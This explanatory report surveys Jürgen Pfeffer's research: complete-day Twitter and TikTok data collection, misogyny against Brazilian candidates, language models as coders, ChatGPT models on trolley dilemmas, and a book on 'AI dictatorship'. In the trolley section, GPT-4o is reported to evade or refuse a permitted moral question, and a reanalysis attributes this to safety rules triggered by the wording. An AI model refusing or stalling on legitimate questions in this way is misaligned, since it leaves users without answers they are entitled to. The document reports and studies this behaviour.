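They divided the day, which began at 15:00 UTC on 20 September, into 86,400 one-second slices and started collecting each slice exactly ten minutes after it had passed. The delay gave users time to delete tweets with typos and Twitter time to remove some that broke its rules. A ten-second delay had proved too short in the earlier test. Downloading one second of tweets could take over a minute at busy times, so the team ran 80 collection processes in parallel, each with its own access key. They would have needed at least 38 keys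 anyway, because each key was limited to 10 million tweets a month.

The result was 374,937,971 tweets from 40,199,195 accounts. About 175,000 accounts, or 0.44%, wrote half of them, while over 95% of accounts sent only one or two. A random sample of tweets therefore overrepresents the most active accounts, so researchers studying typical users have to sample accounts instead. Half of all tweets were retweets, and only 20.8% were original posts that did not share, quote or answer another tweet.

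The team also sorted the 500 most common hashtags by subject. Celebrities accounted for 25.5% of their uses and sex, mostly advertising for escorts, for 25.2%. Politics accounted for 4.7%, and the protests in Iran, which the team counted separately, for another 16.6%. Much published research on Twitter is about politics, and these figures suggest that such research covers a fairly small part of what people posted, at least among tweets with popular hashtags. Nearly 20% of the accounts scored above 0.5 on a program that looks for signs of automation. This is a rough guide to the number of bots, because the result depends on the program and the threshold, and the data doesn't include accounts that only follow others.

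Pfeffer and colleagues call the dataset complete, but in a limited sense. It lacks private tweets, people who only read tweets that day, and tweets that users or Twitter removed within ten minutes, which probably include some of the most abusive ones. They did not compare it with the Firehose, so their confidence in its completeness rests on the query and the earlier test of the Academic API. The dataset covers one day, when the protests in Iran were a major subject.

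Twitter's terms allowed the team to publish only the tweets' ID numbers, so other researchers who want the texts have to request them from the platform or collaborate with the team. When the article appeared in 2023, the team already expected that getting the texts from the platform would become difficult.

### Access to X in 2026

Twitter, which Musk renamed X, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Nobody can now repeat the 24-hour collection in the same way to measure what changed under Musk's ownership.

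In February 2026 X also ended the general free plan for its API and began charging by use. It made an exception for apps that serve the public good (*X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026). The previous flat rates were $200 and $5,000 (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026). Charging by use may make a small study cheaper, but the cost of a large one grows with every post.

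European law may restore some free access. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers the public data they need to study risks to society in the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission decided that X had broken this law. X had set narrow rules on who could apply, delayed its reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked scraping (collecting data directly from web pages), according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission fined X €120 million, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*.

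In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised eligible researchers free access to public data and faster decisions on their applications, and it agreed to stop using contracts to forbid them from scraping, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then undergo an outside audit. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures. The Commission did not say in its announcement how many posts a researcher will be able to fetch, so it's unclear whether anyone could again collect a full day of posts. The United States has announced that it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency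 Case*.

### An hour of TikTok

Pfeffer next tried to collect complete data without relying on an API. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) set out to collect every post uploaded to TikTok within a chosen hour. Pfeffer was one of the four authors, as was Derek Ruths, his co-author on the *Science* article. The study appeared in a journal in 2026. TikTok offers an API to selected researchers, but other scholars had found that its data differed from what the website showed, and it returned no posts from Canada.

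The team worked out how TikTok numbers its posts. Each ID is a string of 64 binary digits. The first 32 give the second in which a user created the post, and the next ten give the millisecond. That leaves 22 digits, or about 4.2 million possible endings for every millisecond, far too many to try. But the researchers examined the IDs of 225,127 known posts and found that TikTok used only a few of these endings, which seemed to depend on the type of item and the data centre that handled it. This let them narrow the search to 504 IDs per millisecond, or about 1.8 billion for an hour.

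They then requested each ID from TikTok's website. The site returned the post if it existed, or an error message giving the reason if it had existed but was no longer available. The requests ran on a cluster of Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, and took five months. The researchers collected everything posted from 17:00 to 18:00 UTC on 10 April 2024, and one minute of each hour over a full day.

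To estimate how many posts they might have missed, they used the Good-Turing method, which infers unseen types from types seen only once. If ten of 10,000 known posts have an ending that occurs nowhere else, the chance that the next post has a new ending is about 10/10,000, or 0.1%. On this basis they estimated their coverage at over 99%. That is probably too high for some regions, because between 3% and 9% of the posts they checked with hashtags for Russia, Japan, Australia and India fell outside the original search. They adjusted their country figures for regional gaps in coverage.

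Users had created about 12 million posts in the hour, and the team estimated 269 million for the whole day. But only 5.2 million of the hour's posts were still available when the researchers requested them two to seven months later. Across both datasets, users or TikTok had deleted about 23% of posts, another 23% were private, and 7% were under review. TikTok reports that it removes about 1% of posts, so users presumably deleted most of the other deleted posts themselves. The count of posts is therefore nearly complete, but the team could study the content of fewer than half of them. The 24-hour Twitter dataset, collected with a ten-minute delay, comes much closer to what users saw on the day.

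The team estimates that 18% of the surviving videos show children (range 13% to 25%). They trained a program to recognise children under 13 on a collection in which 43% of the posts showed them. Children are less common on TikTok as a whole than in that collection, so a larger share of the program's hits will be false alarms, and the true figure may be nearer the bottom of the range. The estimate still gives child-safety researchers a first idea of the scale. TikTok or the user had labelled 0.5% of posts as AI-generated. This figure is a poor guide to the amount today because it dates from April 2024 and the team also found AI-generated posts without labels.

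The data also show how unevenly TikTok distributes attention. Countries in the global south produced 81% of the posts, but those posts averaged about 1,500 views, compared with 2,200 for all posts. More than half of the posts in the hour received no comments.

Steel and colleagues published their code and summary statistics but withheld individual posts to protect users' privacy. Other researchers can use the code to repeat the collection without TikTok's permission, though TikTok could stop them by changing its ID format or refusing such a high volume of requests.

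## Current work at TUM on online abuse, language models and democracy

In recent years Pfeffer has increasingly studied online harm and the political effects of artificial intelligence. The Technical University of Munich's current page on the chair lists his subjects as information and democracy, social media and online public debate, AI and power, and human agency in an increasingly data-driven society. It also describes the critical examination of data and methods as a recurring theme of his research.

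The Technical University of Munich's *Postdoctoral Researchers* page shows some of the topics the group works on. Raji Ghawi, who joined in 2018, studies social networks and how groups change over time. Angelina Voggenreiter, who tested the Academic API with Pfeffer under the name Angelina Mooseder, leads a project on young people's online safety. Dominic Lammert works on digital technology in health care and social services. Miriam Schirmer, a co-author of the TikTok study, is an affiliated researcher based at Northwestern University in the United States.

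Two of Pfeffer's projects are in education, according to the Technical University of Munich. InstaClone (2022 to 2023) was a realistic imitation of a social media platform for teaching adolescents about data and algorithms. LENS (until June 2029) uses simulations and examples of eye movements to teach future teachers what to notice in a classroom. Many of the chair's other publications deal with online abuse. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, lists papers from a project on misogyny that also cover hate speech against LGBTQ communities on TikTok and the effect of "likes" on mental health.

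### Misogyny in Brazil's 2022 elections

Female politicians often face abuse for months, whereas online firestorms pass quickly. In *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections* (2024), Koch, Ghawi, Pfeffer and Janina Steinert asked who receives this abuse and whether it makes candidates post less. The final version appeared in *Information, Communication & Society* (Koch, Ghawi and colleagues, 2025).

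In the 2024 version, the team started with all 4,292 women running for office and found Twitter accounts for 977 of them. They kept the 445 whom other users had mentioned at least 100 times between January and November 2022. They used the Academic API to collect about 10 million tweets by or about these candidates.

Two people read 6,000 of the tweets and marked each one as misogynistic or not. The researchers then trained a program on these examples to recognise remarks that a general filter for offensive language would miss, such as praise for a candidate's looks that ignores her competence. The program classified 263,900 tweets, or 2.7%, as misogynistic, and the share rose as the election approached.

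The two readers had also found 2.7% in their sample, which supports the total. It is less clear how often the program classified individual tweets correctly. Koch and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.1%, but this must come from a different mix of tweets than the full dataset. If 2.7% of tweets are misogynistic and a program flags 2.7%, it classifies at least 94.6% correctly, even if every tweet it flags is harmless. The reported accuracy also doesn't show how many of the 263,900 were really misogynistic.

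To find out who received the most abuse, the researchers used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts that estimates the effect of one characteristic, such as age, while holding the others constant. Visibility mattered most. A tenfold increase in mentions was associated with about 13 times as many misogynistic tweets (coefficient 2.55 on a logarithmic scale; e<sup>2.55</sup> ≈ 12.8), so abuse grew slightly faster than attention.

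Koch and colleagues write in their summary that left-wing candidates received more attacks, but in their regression table centrists received the most. Compared with otherwise similar centrists, left-wing candidates received about a third as many misogynistic tweets and right-wing candidates just under half as many. Koch and colleagues also write that candidates aged 30 or under received more than any other age group, although in the table those aged 41 to 50 received about 8% more than the youngest group. The method treats each tweet as an independent event, but people often join in attacks together, so small differences between groups are less certain than they look.

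The main claim is that abuse silences candidates. For each candidate, the team compared the number of misogynistic tweets she received in one week with the number of tweets she sent in the next. They used a clustering program to find and exclude her ordinary weeks, defined as the group with few attacks and few tweets. They then pooled the remaining weeks of 143 candidates who had received enough abuse to analyse. When attacks were one standard deviation higher, candidates sent 0.31 standard deviations fewer tweets the following week.

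This method can produce such a result even if abuse has no effect. Suppose that attacks and tweets are unrelated and that the number of each is high in half of all weeks. If a researcher removes the weeks in which both numbers are low, every remaining week with few attacks has many tweets, but only half of the weeks with many attacks do. Attacks then seem to reduce tweeting. The team's clustering is less crude, but it also removes weeks with few attacks and few tweets.

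The timing of the election is another problem. Abuse rose before the vote on 2 October, and the data continue to the end of November. Candidates probably tweet less once a campaign is over, so a week of heavy abuse just before the vote would often precede a quiet one even if the abuse had no effect. A better test would keep all the weeks and control for the date.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study men and do not know whether candidates read the abuse. They think they have underestimated the silencing effect, because the worst tweets may have disappeared before they collected the data and some women may have decided not to run at all. A Swedish survey they cite makes the effect plausible, since more female than male members of parliament said they had posted less because of online hate. But the Brazilian data support it only weakly, and the Technical University of Munich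 goes too far when it says the study documents how misogyny silences candidates.

### Language models and human coders

The readers of the Brazilian tweets chose between two labels that the researchers had set in advance. Social scientists call this deductive coding. In inductive coding, they derive the labels from the texts. A researcher reading interviews about phones, for example, might label one remark "mobility" and later assign it to a broader category. Inductive coding can take weeks, so researchers would like to use large language models, AI systems trained on text to produce and classify language, for some of it.

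In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), Parfenova, Marfurt, Pfeffer and a fourth author compared such models with human experts. They treated the short labels on 1,000 quotations as the correct answers. Of the quotations, 600 came from social science studies, where three to five people had labelled each one separately and then agreed on one label. The other 400 were restaurant and laptop reviews that sociologists had labelled.

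The team tested six freely available models: Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Vicuna, Gemma and TinyLlama. They used 900 quotations for training and 100 for testing. They tried the models with no examples, with one to five examples in the request, and after fine-tuning (further training) on the labelled quotations.

They scored the results with ROUGE and BERTScore. ROUGE counts shared words, so "weather" and "weather forecast" score well, but "weather" and "rain" score zero. BERTScore uses another language model to compare meanings, and identical phrases score 1. Without examples, the six models had BERTScores between 0.67 and 0.71. After fine-tuning, Falcon and Mistral did best, with 0.77. Most of the improvement came from the first 100 or so examples, which is useful for researchers who can't label thousands.

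To compare the models with people, three experts labelled 15 sentences and rated how difficult each one was. They then scored one another's labels, the models' labels and the agreed labels from 1 to 5. The models did better on easy sentences and the experts on difficult ones. For an easy sentence about asking a voice assistant for the weather, the agreed label was "weather", and models produced "weather forecast" and "weather prediction". The experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command", which are more abstract and don't mention the weather.

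Parfenova and colleagues also calculated each label's deviation from the agreed label by subtracting the agreed label's average mark from the label's own average. If the experts gave a model's label a 4 and the agreed label a 3, the deviation was +1. They take a small deviation as a sign that a label is close to the agreed one, but two labels with quite different meanings can receive the same mark, so the deviation shows which label the experts preferred rather than how similar the two are.

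The comparison also favours the models because five of the six had trained on hundreds of agreed labels, while the experts had only a general definition of a code. With similar examples, the experts might have chosen plainer labels too. They also agreed little with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.2, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The comparison used only three experts and 15 sentences, so the difference between easy and difficult texts is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger study.

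Newer work on deductive coding also suggests that the difficulty of the text matters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three researchers compared their own labels with those of language models, using the same written instructions. Subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, and less often where the models disagreed. This fits the Munich team's low agreement, though choosing from a list is easier than inventing labels.

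Parfenova and Pfeffer have since worked with David Graus on the next stage, in which researchers group labels into broader categories. TUM lists their paper on political debates among Pfeffer's 2026 publications.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Pfeffer has also studied how language models answer people who ask for moral advice. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared two OpenAI models on two famous dilemmas. The article appeared online in December 2025 and in the journal's 2026 volume.

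In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians judge actions by their overall consequences and would usually save the five in both cases. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they have better results, and many of them object to using the man's body to stop the trolley.

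The psychologist Joshua Greene has linked utilitarian judgements in humans to slower, more deliberate thinking, so the researchers wanted to know whether models that are better at reasoning also give more utilitarian answers. They tested GPT-4o (6 August 2024 version) and o1-mini (12 September 2024 version). OpenAI designed the o1 models to work through a problem before answering. The team sent each dilemma to each model 1,000 times, giving only its name, and asked for a "yes" or "no" and the number of deaths.

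| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | Evasive answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Excluding refusals, o1-mini recommended pushing the man off the footbridge in 60% of its answers, while GPT-4o never did. Pfeffer and colleagues call this a utilitarian turn. The footbridge result matters more than the lever result, because many people who reject utilitarianism would also pull the lever.

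The authors acknowledge that they tested neither other wordings nor other companies' models. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich did vary the wording. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, two of them reasoning models. OpenAI had by then retired o1-mini. Some of the results, as the share of "yes" answers, were:

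| Model | Reasoning model | Trolley, original wording | Trolley, described in full | Footbridge, original wording | Footbridge, described in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | Yes | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

On the trolley problem, the two kinds of model no longer differ once the request includes a description of the scene. GPT-4o also answered "yes" 99% of the time when Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, instead of "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich concludes that the original question had triggered safety rules against giving such advice. GPT-4o's reluctance is therefore weak evidence of its moral views.

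The footbridge result is more robust, since only the reasoning models recommended pushing the man when the request described the scene. But it also depends on the wording, because GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, called pushing him permissible 92% of the time.

The o1-mini model also probably does not represent reasoning models in general. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, researchers asked models whom a driverless car should save. o1-mini almost always preferred the larger group, while the full o1 model behaved much like GPT-4o. Pfeffer and colleagues may partly have measured a peculiarity of one small model. Much newer models have since appeared, and users cannot predict their behavior from the percentages for 2024 versions.

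Himmelreich nevertheless supports the team's call for continuous monitoring, and found another reason for it. The same version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to the same trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or another part of the system around the model. Researchers who used Twitter's data had a similar problem because the company could change its feeds without telling them.

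Pfeffer had used ChatGPT as an example of this difficulty in a lecture in Bamberg on 6 May 2025, hosted by the educational research institute LIfBi. In the abstract, *The Challenges of Measuring Human Behavior With Non-Traditional Data Sources and Methods* (LIfBi, 2025), he extends his and Ruths's earlier warnings about social media data to other digital data, such as eye-tracking records. According to LIfBi's account of the lecture, *When ChatGPT calculates morality* (2025), Pfeffer concluded that the quality of such data is almost impossible to judge and that carefully checked samples remain irreplaceable.

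Pfeffer also said that opaque chatbots were more likely to harm their users' moral judgement than to improve it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) provide some evidence for this in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*. They found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice, that the advice influenced even people who knew it came from a chatbot, and that participants underestimated its influence. But the experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and it cannot show whether consistent advice from a later version would do harm or good.

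### *The Open Future and Its Enemies*

In 2026 Pfeffer joined the public debate about how societies should govern digital technology with two co-written works. He wrote *The Power of 10: New Rules for the Digital World* with Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff, Christiane Wendehorst and four others, and *The Open Future and Its Enemies* with the journalist Matthias Pfeffer and the lawyer Paul Nemitz. Nemitz was responsible for introducing the EU's data protection law at the European Commission, according to the publisher Dietz Verlag. The English edition of *The Open Future and Its Enemies* came out on 17 April with the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a political foundation in Brussels (FEPS, *The open future and its enemies*, 2026).

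Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026), in *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, use the term "AI dictatorship" for a state in which companies and governments jointly use AI to watch and steer the population. It does not require machines smarter than humans, only "an alliance of super-rich companies with super-powerful states." In their view, such control already exists in China, and the alliance between the Trump administration and large technology companies is a step towards it.

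They first argue that nobody can calculate the future. Chance plays a part in physics, there are mathematical limits to what computers can work out, and people can always decide to do something new. An AI system can only project patterns from past data. Yet companies promise prediction, and they can make their predictions come true by influencing people. For example, a platform might predict that a user will become angry about immigration, then show them posts that make them angry. The companies with the most personal data gain the most influence, and autocrats want the same tools to detect and suppress opposition.

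The paper then contrasts this with democracy. An engineer can combine many goals into one score and try to maximize it. Citizens have no such score for freedom, equality and justice, which often conflict, so they have to keep negotiating. If they leave these decisions to automated systems, they give up the process that makes the decisions legitimate.

The political part of this argument is stronger than the part about physics and mathematics. An insurer can forecast the number of car accidents next year without knowing who will crash. A government that uses surveillance to guess which citizens will protest can do great harm if it is right most of the time, even if no one can predict the future exactly.

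Pfeffer and colleagues also regard much of the talk about AI wiping out humanity as a distraction from the power that companies already have. They do accept that nobody has solved the technical problem of controlling very capable systems. One of their own proposals, independent testing before sale, could help with both dangers. Their main demands are:

- outside checks on AI systems before they reach the market, as with new cars;
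- competition law that lets authorities stop a company from becoming dominant, even if it has not abused its position;
- rules that make competing services work together, and action against Nvidia for tying its software to its chips;
- legal responsibility for platforms over the content they distribute, as for news organisations;
- public money for European computing infrastructure and open alternatives, such as the social network Mastodon;
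- a right to a human decision and a human explanation.

They want the strictest rules for the largest companies and more freedom for small ones, and call this "smart regulation". They also advise readers to use services that collect less data, to complain to data protection authorities and to take part in politics.

Opponents of such policies, including the investor Peter Thiel, argue that Europe's rules stifle innovation. Pfeffer and colleagues reply that this claim lacks reliable evidence and that environmental law created markets for cleaner technology. They cite the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. Nemitz discussed the book in Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, which summarises the book's view that three decades of too little regulation produced today's concentration of wealth and power.

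The environmental examples show that regulation can encourage innovation, but they don't show that rules for AI will. It is much harder to measure whether an AI system serves the common good than whether a river has become cleaner, and the authors themselves say that people disagree about what the common good is. The authors also want broadly worded laws that courts interpret as technology changes. Such laws last longer, but they leave companies unsure of what they may do, and a small company can afford fewer lawyers than Google. Unless regulators give small companies clear guidance, broad laws could strengthen the corporations that the authors want to restrain.
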